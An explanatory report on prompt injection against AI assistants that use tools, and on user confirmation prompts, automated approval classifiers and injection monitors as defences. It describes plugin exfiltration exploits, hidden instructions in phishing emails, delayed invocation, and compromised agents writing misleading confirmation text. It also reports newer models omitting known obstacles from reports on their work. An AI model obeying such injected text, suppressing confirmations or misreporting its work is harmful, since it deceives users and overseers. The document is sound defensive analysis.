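# User Confirmation Prompts as a Defense Against Injected Tool Calls

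## How hidden instructions trigger tool calls, and where a confirmation prompt steps in

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Gemini can search messages, send replies and buy things for its user if it has access to a mailbox, calendar or browser. It also reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as incoming email, shared documents and web pages. Anyone who can add text to one of these sources can include instructions. In a prompt injection, an AI model follows such instructions as if they came from its user.

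A confirmation prompt is a common defense that pauses an action until the user allows or refuses it. For example, the assistant might show the user an email and wait for a click before sending it. How much protection this provides depends on how the action came about, and therefore on how a model uses tools.

### How a model uses tools

A language model only produces text. In *ChatGPT plugins*, its March 2023 announcement of add-ons that link ChatGPT to outside services, OpenAI explained that this text can contain useful instructions, but that another process has to follow them. That process is ordinary software. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, known as a tool call, the software carries it out.

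OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, uses a question about the weather in Paris as its example. The application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool, and the model returns a tool call with Paris as the location. The application runs the weather code and sends the temperature back to the model, along with the original question and the tool call. The model then writes an answer or, if the task requires more turns, returns another tool call and the process repeats. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same arrangement, in which the model returns a structured request and the developer's code runs the function.

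So conventional code always runs between the model's request and the action, and it can check the request, hold it or discard it. But the loop also adds the result of every tool call to the text from which the model produces its next output. If the result is an email, that text now contains the words of whoever wrote the email alongside the user's request.

### Why the model may obey a stranger

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because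 a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks text as either instruction or data.

Developers can label outside material as data or train a model to prioritize its user's instructions. David C accepts that such measures lower the risk, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He is even more wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters also have less to match as attacks move on from crude commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion con artists use on people.

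The attacker does not need any access to the assistant. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could control an application by planting text where the application would later retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection. Text or images that someone other than the user could have written or altered are untrusted content, which for an assistant that reads email includes most of the inbox.

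Computer security has an older name for the result, the confused deputy. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs into runnable form) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

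A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority. The compiler was one because it could touch a file that the user had no right to touch, and it had no way to separate the authority it held from the system from the authority it held from the user. Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applies the term to AI assistants. It fits well because an assistant has the user's right to read and delete mail, but can act on instructions from the sender of an email, who has no such right.

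The comparison does not extend to the solution. Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler could have written the debugging output only on the user's own authority. David C agrees that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls the language model "inherently confusable" and advises them to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

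### The 2023 plugin case and the first fixes

ChatGPT's plugins took this from theory to a working demonstration within about two months. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had warned that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. In April, Willison (2023) asked in *Prompt injection* how anyone could be certain that an email read through one plugin would not trigger actions in another.

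Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the weakness in May. His post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* recounts how he first noticed it in a trivial form, when text on a web page led ChatGPT to start a flight search through the Expedia plugin with no further input from the user. He then looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's, which could reach a user's email, files and workplace chat. According to Willison's summary in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, a plugin called WebPilot read a web page whose contents led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier and pass information from it to an outside server, without asking the user at any point.

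ChatGPT sometimes asked for permission on its own, but the question was just model output, and Rehberger found that text on the page could make the model less likely to ask it. An injection can therefore suppress a safeguard that relies on the model to ask.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring an authenticated confirmation, tied to the user's own login. Without authentication, an injected instruction could have made ChatGPT open an approval link in the chat and approve its own request. Moving the approval outside the chat prevented this, but users had to go to Zapier's website and approve each request, according to Saif's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*. Saif, who worked on another email plugin, thought this made for a worse experience and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground, but nobody in the thread offered one.

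OpenAI then required plugins to enforce user confirmation before taking an action if they were to be accepted into its plugin store. A forum reply to Dariel in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases* lists this requirement among the review criteria and gives Zapier as the example to follow. In June 2023, OpenAI gave similar advice to developers building their own applications. Its announcement, which Willison quoted in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, recommended having the user confirm before the application does anything that matters outside it, such as emailing someone, publishing a post or buying something.

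Enforcement was incomplete. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger went through the 445 plugins approved at the time and found 51 that used OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a service access to an account. Using OAuth is a fair sign that a plugin can act in the user's name. He tried a few of these plugins and found more with the same weakness. One was Chat with Code, through which a web page could cause ChatGPT to make a user's private code repositories public. He does not say exactly how many plugins he tried, so a failure rate can't be calculated, but at least one plugin with serious powers had passed the review.

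Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes how a Reddit user watched ChatGPT unexpectedly post an entry to the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently with no attacker involved. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI withdrew Chat with Code because the plugin didn't require user confirmation.

Rehberger also pointed to a gap in the rule. It applied to plugins "taking an action", which most people would read as sending, buying or deleting, but the email demonstration caused harm by reading. A request to open a web page can leak private text in the page's address. OpenAI had limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, not submitting forms, and acknowledged that this reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Zapier's approval prompt for each request would catch a suspicious attempt to read the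 mailbox, but a rule that covers only changes to the outside world might not.

OpenAI has since retired those plugins, and their successor included a flag for marking a tool call as consequential. The company now uses "plugin" for a different system, and its current *Plugin guidelines* keep the older principle. Developers must label each tool according to whether it only reads data and whether its effects may be destructive, but the labels do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations.

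### Where the confirmation prompt sits

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the latest email from a colleague. The model writes a tool call to fetch the message, the software runs it and returns the text of the email, and the model writes a summary. Few people would want a confirmation prompt here, because the only tool call was read-only and the user had plainly asked for it.

Now suppose the email also contains an instruction to delete other messages. The fetch goes as before, but the model's next output may be a second tool call, one that requests a deletion. This is a consequential action, a tool call with effects outside the conversation. The confirmation prompt belongs after the model has written the request and before the software executes it. The user, who wanted a summary, sees a request to delete mail and refuses, so the injection does no harm even though it steered the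 model.

The instruction in the same example email might target only the summary, in which case no confirmation prompt would appear. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign, analyzed by the security company Barracuda, whose messages contained an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. The hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text had the assistant add a false priority item about a supplier's changed payment details, to nudge an employee into wiring money to the attacker. The assistant does not have to make a consequential tool call in either case. The employee trusts the summary and makes the payment. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier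 details, which puts a check in the company's payment process, where it can still work. Barracuda adds that no single control would stop every variation, and it did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Where there is a tool call to stop, three conditions have to hold.

**The confirmation prompt must appear.** The plugin case shows that this can fail because the developer never built a prompt, or because the model was responsible for requesting confirmation and injected text caused it to skip that step. The surrounding software can prevent the second failure by forcing the pause regardless of the model's output. Someone still has to decide which tool calls trigger the pause, and the leak through a page request shows that a dangerous call can easily look harmless.

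A confirmation prompt must show truthfully what will happen. If the model describes the action after reading untrusted content, the attacker may influence the description too. It is safer for the software to display the tool call itself, with the real recipient and the real text. In April 2023, Willison advised showing users the email and letting them review it before it is sent. Rehberger wanted users to see which plugin would run and what data it would receive, perhaps with the chance to edit that data first. Even an accurate prompt can leave out something important. For example, "Open this web page?" may be true without revealing that the address contains a line from the user's inbox.

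**The user must judge the action correctly.** OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* tells users to check, before they confirm, that the action looks right and that they are comfortable with the information it shares. This is easy in the summary example, since a deletion has nothing to do with what the user asked for. It is much harder when the user has told the assistant to go through the inbox and do whatever is needed, because almost any action might then be part of the job. OpenAI advises against such broad instructions because they make the model easier to mislead, and they probably make the user easier to mislead as well. The user must also read the message in order to judge the action, and approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread after many harmless ones, makes that doubtful.

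If each of the three conditions held 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, all three would hold about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are only an illustration, and real attacks are not random, because an attacker who knows which condition is weakest will target it.

Some people who build and study these assistants consider user confirmation necessary, because a model that may mistake a stranger's instructions for its user's should not take consequential actions unchecked. Others argue that people approve requests too readily for their answers to be reliable. A third group thinks developers should build the assistant so that hidden instructions cannot steer it, for instance by separating the model that reads untrusted content from the model that can use tools.

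## The case for asking the user: when ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Operator ask

One reason to ask users for confirmation is that models still follow some injected instructions. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks, and the training has helped. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship of July 2026, withstood 96.23 percent of attacks. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent in September, according to its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But ChatGPT does not use Astra by default. In October the defaults became GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. These withstood 97.13 and 95.80 percent of attacks, respectively, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, which means Luna failed about once in 24 attacks.

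An attacker can also try again. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks and estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27 percent.

If some injections will always get through, someone other than the model should check the action before it does harm. The user is well placed to do this because they know what they asked for, which an injected model is no longer following, and they don't have to recognize an attack. The check remains useful when attackers change their wording, and it also catches ordinary mistakes.

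TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an agent without such a check. GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, and got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A person asked to approve that price would probably have refused. TechRepublic argues that human approval should stay mandatory for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations.

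None of this helps unless the confirmation prompt appears when needed. Vendors mainly arrange that in two ways, by having software force the pause or by training the model to ask.

### Confirmations that software enforces

GPT Actions, OpenAI's successor to the 2023 plugins, connect a customized version of ChatGPT to an outside service through the service's API, the interface it offers to other programs. The developer lists the API's operations in a file and can attach a field called `x-openai-isConsequential` to any of them. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives the example of a to-do list with two operations. One returns the list using GET, the web's standard request for fetching data. The other changes the list using POST, a standard request for submitting data, and the developer has set its field to `true`.

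Suppose the user asks ChatGPT to add milk to the list. The model writes the tool call, and ChatGPT shows a confirmation prompt and changes the list only if the user agrees. If the user adds eggs the next day, ChatGPT asks again, because `true` also removes the "always allow" button. With `false`, ChatGPT would still have shown the prompt, but the user could have clicked that button to stop future prompts for that operation.

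The GET operation in the example has no such field, so ChatGPT applies the default, which is `false` for every GET and `true` for everything else. This default is sensible because if a developer forgets the field, an operation that changes something still gets a confirmation prompt every time.

The rule no longer depends on the model's output, which is the important improvement on 2023, when a web page could make ChatGPT less likely to ask the user. Injected text may still cause the model to request a change to the to-do list, but it can't edit the field in the developer's file.

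Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same field. According to Microsoft's guide for plugin developers, Copilot by default shows the user the data it is about to send to a plugin and lets them allow or decline. It normally offers "always allow" for GET operations but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE, which create, change or delete data. With a reminders API, for example, the user could permanently approve looking up reminders, but Copilot would ask every time it created one. Developers can override either setting.

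Developers can also write the text of the confirmation prompt. If they don't, Copilot uses their description of the function. Because developers write this text in advance, an injected email can't change it, but the text is also generic. In Microsoft's sample, Copilot asks whether to allow searching for budgets, and it would ask the same question whether the user wanted the search or a stranger's email had triggered it. The user has to look at the data being sent to find any difference.

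### What sorting by operation type misses

GET and POST describe how a request affects the service that receives it, but not what someone could do with the data it returns. Fetching a user's private mail doesn't change the mailbox, so the default rules class it as harmless, along with checking the weather.

A user who often asks for email summaries has a good reason to click "always allow" for reading mail. An injection can then make the assistant fetch any message without asking the user. If the assistant can also open web pages, a second GET request can leak the message, much as in the 2023 plugin case.

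The labels are also only as reliable as the developer's judgment. By web convention, a GET request should not change anything, but a developer can build one that does. Microsoft advises developers to mark every action with side effects as `true`, yet its own example of an override sets the field to `false` for creating a reminder. That exception is defensible because an unwanted reminder does little damage, but such exceptions are made by developers, who want the product to run smoothly, while users bear the risk.

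A developer could fix the problem in the mailbox example by marking reading mail as consequential, which both companies' rules allow. The assistant would then ask the user for confirmation before every summary.

ChatGPT's current settings let users make more of this choice themselves. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four levels for connected apps:

- "Always ask" requires approval both for reading app data and for making changes.
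- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or be denied.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts for supported actions.

The third level considers an action's possible consequences rather than only its operation type. OpenAI says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and sharing health or financial details. This level treats disclosure as a risk, which the GET and POST defaults did not. The second level still sorts by operation type, so a user who picks it again agrees in advance to any reading of private mail.

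OpenAI leaves the most permissive option, "Allow all actions", out of the standard account-wide menu, although individual apps may offer it. Users can't choose "Always allow" as a lasting answer to an approval request if their employer manages their workspace or if the action needs additional safety review. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive request without asking the user.

Unlike one-time approval, a standing permission covers future requests the user hasn't seen, which may include some caused by an injection. For example, when a user clicks "Allow low-risk actions" on a request, ChatGPT carries out that action and stops asking about later low-risk actions on the same account.

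### Confirmations that the model requests

Operator, the browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, looked at screenshots and used a pointer and keyboard instead of calling labeled operations. A single click can open a menu or buy a pair of shoes, and the click alone doesn't show which. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before it finalized a consequential action.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model was first run without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind users might give it. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and five of these were hard to reverse or potentially serious. For example, it sent an email to the wrong recipient and put the wrong date on a medication reminder. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced this risk by about 90 percent.

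OpenAI tested the trained model on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. Its confirmation recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which it asked, averaged 92 percent, so it went ahead without asking in about one in 12 of those cases.

ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with other tools, followed in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91 percent, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. Recall was higher for the most critical actions, at 100 percent for financial transactions and for changing permissions on files and similar items, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes communications.

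Those figures are now history, but later models have not moved far from them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for several generations.

| Model | All actions needing confirmation | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
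| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The scores show no steady progress toward 100 percent, though the tests may have differed between releases, and errors in the tests may account for part of the shortfall. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began putting the confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, so it can update the policy quickly. Developers who use the model in their own products can customize the policy.

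### Recall under attack

OpenAI lists confirmations as a defense against both mistakes and prompt injection, but it reports ChatGPT agent's recall only for mistakes, which are cases where the model tries to do what the user wants and gets something wrong. The company ran separate tests for injections.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios to which earlier versions had been susceptible. Without any safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62 percent of them. Prompt instructions lowered this to 47 percent, and the final model was susceptible in 23 percent. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and judged only one truly concerning. Because the scenarios came from past failures, 23 percent is a poor guide to how often real attacks would work. Attackers would also look for new weaknesses in the final model.

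The 23 percent injection success rate and the 8 percent rate at which the model fails to ask can't simply be multiplied, because a single injection can cause both failures. If the failures were unrelated, fewer than 2 percent of injections should lead to an action the user never sees. In the worst case, every successful injection also suppresses the confirmation, and the figure stays at 23 percent. The published Operator results don't show where between 2 and 23 percent the true figure lies.

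A confirmation question can itself be misleading, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. The user had told Operator to check their email, and one message contained a request to complete a survey. The safeguard worked in that Operator asked before proceeding, but it described the survey as something the user had requested. A hurried user could easily have accepted that description.

OpenAI also used a separate model, the prompt injection monitor, to watch Operator's screen and pause the task if it detected a likely attack. This could pause the task even when Operator didn't detect a problem, as long as the monitor recognized the attack. In a test with 77 injection attempts, the monitor caught all but one, a borderline case that had not fooled Operator. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor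 within a day, raising the share of attacks it caught from 79 to 99 percent.

On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also had a watch mode that paused the task whenever the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent kept this feature and, after entering a sensitive site, left it on for the rest of the task. Watch mode can confirm that someone has the page open, but not that they are reading it.

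OpenAI itself makes a modest claim for these measures. It calls confirmations, watch mode and refusals of high-risk tasks "speed bumps" for attackers.

### Confirmations help less with leaks

The model behind ChatGPT agent was much better at asking before a payment, where its scores were near perfect, than at resisting data leaks. It ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser 95 percent of the time, but resisted only 78 percent of attempts to extract data already in the conversation and 67 percent of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. One version of Operator had done slightly better on both leak tests, with 80 and 75 percent. OpenAI tested the model without its other protections, so the complete product should have leaked less.

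Tests of newer models have the same gap. OpenAI placed several of them in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and measured how often they caused unintended harm with and without a confirmation policy. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, rather than injections, made the tasks difficult, so these results also concern mistakes.

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent and its data exfiltration (data going where it shouldn't) from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra was much safer without the policy and gained less from it. Its unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, while its data exfiltration was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it.

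A plausible reason is that a purchase has an obvious final step at which to ask. A leak may have no such step, because the model can disclose information while filling in a form or sharing a document for a seemingly legitimate purpose. A rule about confirming disclosures won't help if the model doesn't recognize that it is making one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the company's highlights, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Such omissions matter when a model writes its own confirmation prompts, because the user depends on the model for a full account of what they are approving.

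### Protection that follows the data

In early 2025, Rehberger demonstrated two weaknesses that show what a confirmation rule has to cover. Operator could leak private data through a step that needed no confirmation. In Gemini, a restriction applied only to the turn in which untrusted content arrived, so an injected tool call could still run in a later turn (delayed invocation).

The Gemini restriction applied only at a particular moment, but the text of an email stays in the conversation after the assistant has summarized it and can influence a tool call several turns later. A restriction has to last as long as the untrusted content remains in the conversation, or apply to dangerous actions whenever they occur.

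Operator asked for confirmation only before actions on a list, and the data left by a route that wasn't on it. An assistant can send data out through an email, a web address, a form field, an image link or a changed sharing setting. An attacker needs only one of these routes, so a confirmation prompt on email alone isn't enough. It is safer to start with the data that needs protecting and work out where it could go. Some designs do this by tracking where each piece of data came from.

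Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes Gemini's defenses against indirect injection. Google trained the model on attacks and added classifiers to screen emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. It also surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task. In case an injection gets past these layers, Gemini asks for confirmation before certain risky actions. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events and asks whether to go ahead. When one of the defenses stops an attack, Gemini notifies the user and links to an explanation.

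A confirmation requirement for deletions still applies five turns after Gemini reads a malicious invitation, so it can stop a delayed invocation that a one-turn restriction would miss. The level of protection depends on which actions require confirmation. Google gives deleting a calendar event as an example but doesn't provide a full list or report how often Gemini asks when it should. It credits outside researchers, including Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, with helping to test and refine its defenses.

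Google relies on other defenses against data leaks. Gemini does not display images from external addresses, so an attack cannot leak data through them even if it goes undetected. Gemini also removes links from its answers that Google's Safe Browsing service identifies as unsafe, but this protection is weaker because the service can miss a dangerous link.

OpenAI closed some routes in a similar way when it launched ChatGPT agent. It turned off the agent's memory so that an injection could not extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user. It also limited network requests from the agent's terminal, where it runs code, to GET requests for images and certain datasets. GET requests are harmless by default under the consequential flag, but OpenAI restricted even these. Such limits make the assistant less useful, but they don't depend on the user's attention or on the model's decision to ask. OpenAI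 said it might revisit both limits, and lifting either would reopen a route that another safeguard would have to cover.

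## The case against relying on the user: approval fatigue and automated review

In April 2023, Willison called human approval the best defense then available against injected tool calls, but predicted that it would probably fail. He argued that people use an assistant to avoid tedious work, so if it asks about everything, they will learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. This approval fatigue would undermine even an assistant with perfect confirmation recall. Willison offered no data, but researchers have since tested whether people catch dangerous requests.

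### What approval rates can show

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reported 93 percent.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 200 deserves a refusal. A user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.5 percent of them, and a user who read nothing would approve 100 percent, so Claude Code users, at 97 percent, refuse more often than either.

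Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different approach, while a command that runs tests gives them little to object to.

Users' settings are stronger evidence because they show people choosing not to be asked. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 80 of them partly to automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid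 answering hundreds of requests per session.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

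Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic's approval classifier, a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
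| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier, refusing only about 5 percent of the commands it missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits Willison's prediction, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached a fiftieth request may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue built up during the session also can't explain why about 83 percent of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Many either didn't read the request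 or didn't recognize the danger.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the announcement that made automatic review the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged anything they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have wanted to get through the task.

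The planted commands were dangerous but not necessarily the kind an injection would produce. An attacker would try to make a command look routine, which could fool more people. But an injected action may also have nothing to do with the user's task, which would make it easier to spot.

The 89 percent figure also doesn't account for false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic had measured false alarms in March, when an earlier version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees.

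### People catch some dangers more often than others

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher block rate among people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions exceeded the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

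Not all of the seven actions were harmful. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68 percent of the actions. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

The confirmation prompts in this study described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. That probably helped participants, since "buy a $25 lounge pass" is easier to judge than a line of code. The study also took only about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so participants had little chance to get used to harmless requests. Dangerous requests are much rarer in real use. The assistant in the study also exceeded its task without an injection.

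People did far worse when the agent itself was deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6 percent had noticed something. The figure was 20 percent with a reminder beside every response and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. The paper's headline figure is that only 2.7 percent correctly identified the attack.

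The paper measures whether people notice a deception, not whether they approve a tool call. The situation it tests is closer to phishing emails that corrupt an assistant's summary than to a request to delete mail. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rates.

The interrupting alert raised detection from 9.8 to 50 percent in a web search task, where participants could easily check the answer. In an email task that took more checking, detection rose only from 9.3 to 15 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify. They also found that some people who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe.

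Browser makers faced the same problem years earlier. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 7.2 percent of Firefox's malware warnings but 70.2 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity. So people don't ignore every warning, contrary to what earlier laboratory studies had suggested.

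Clicking through a warning can also be an informed choice. SSL warnings often came from badly configured websites rather than attacks, and a user might have good reason to trust the site, whereas malware warnings were almost always correct. A typical confirmation prompt is more like an SSL warning because it appears often and the action is usually harmless. Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that people pay less attention when warnings are frequent.

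Their review of older research gives another reason to treat Anthropic's 13.6 percent with caution. In one laboratory study, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

### Asking less often, or about the whole plan

If users stop reading permission requests because there are too many, developers can ask less often. One way is to automatically approve commands that run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent. The protection then depends on a correctly configured sandbox instead of the user's attention. A sandbox helps less with sending email, because the message has to leave the sandbox.

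Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if dangerous actions still require approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several policies in a simulation where each request made the user more likely to approve the next. When the assistant asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 percent of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without asking. The simulation assumed the fatigue effect, so the exact figures matter less than this gap in the policy's coverage.

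Yan tested two ways of asking users for fewer approvals. In the first, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, no better than people who answered all 18 requests. In the second, participants first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

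These participants' block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action, yet they felt just as much in control. The study doesn't show why they approved so much. Its sessions were also too short to show whether fewer requests would help someone who uses an assistant all day.

Another option is to ask the user to approve a whole plan, which gives them context that a single request may lack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, sharing a folder might look harmless to a user who doesn't know that the assistant has just put a confidential file in it.

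The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people do engage with them. But the user usually approves a plan before the assistant has read the email or web page that contains an injection, so approval offers little protection unless something then holds the assistant to the plan.

### Showing what will actually run

The security company Checkmarx showed that a compromised coding agent could display a harmless description in its confirmation prompt while a different command ran. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes that separate, trusted software should write the prompt from the actual command and run only what the user approved.

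The command itself may reveal little, for instance if it runs a script stored in another file. Weng's prototype reads such scripts where it can and flags whatever it can't explain. In a test on 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs, it flagged 90 percent and let the rest through silently.

But it also marked 87 percent of 28,798 examples of normal commands as impossible to inspect. If each of those triggered a confirmation prompt, approval fatigue would return. The developer could have the software trust more programs, but every abuse it missed used programs it already trusted. Weng did not test whether people understand an accurate confirmation prompt.

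This trade-off is probably less severe for everyday assistants, since an email's recipient and text need no decoding.

### Predicting what the user would say

An assistant could also learn a user's preferences and answer some permission requests on the user's behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. Their model combined each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people and predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the model answered only with high confidence, and fell to 66.9 percent when it had none of the person's earlier decisions to use.

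A model that predicts users' preferences could spare them many routine questions, but it does not detect attacks. Someone who usually shares their address with travel companies may not want to share it when a malicious web page requests it.

Past approvals may also be a poor guide to what people want. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If the assistant learns from those approvals, it may mistake fatigue for consent and stop asking.

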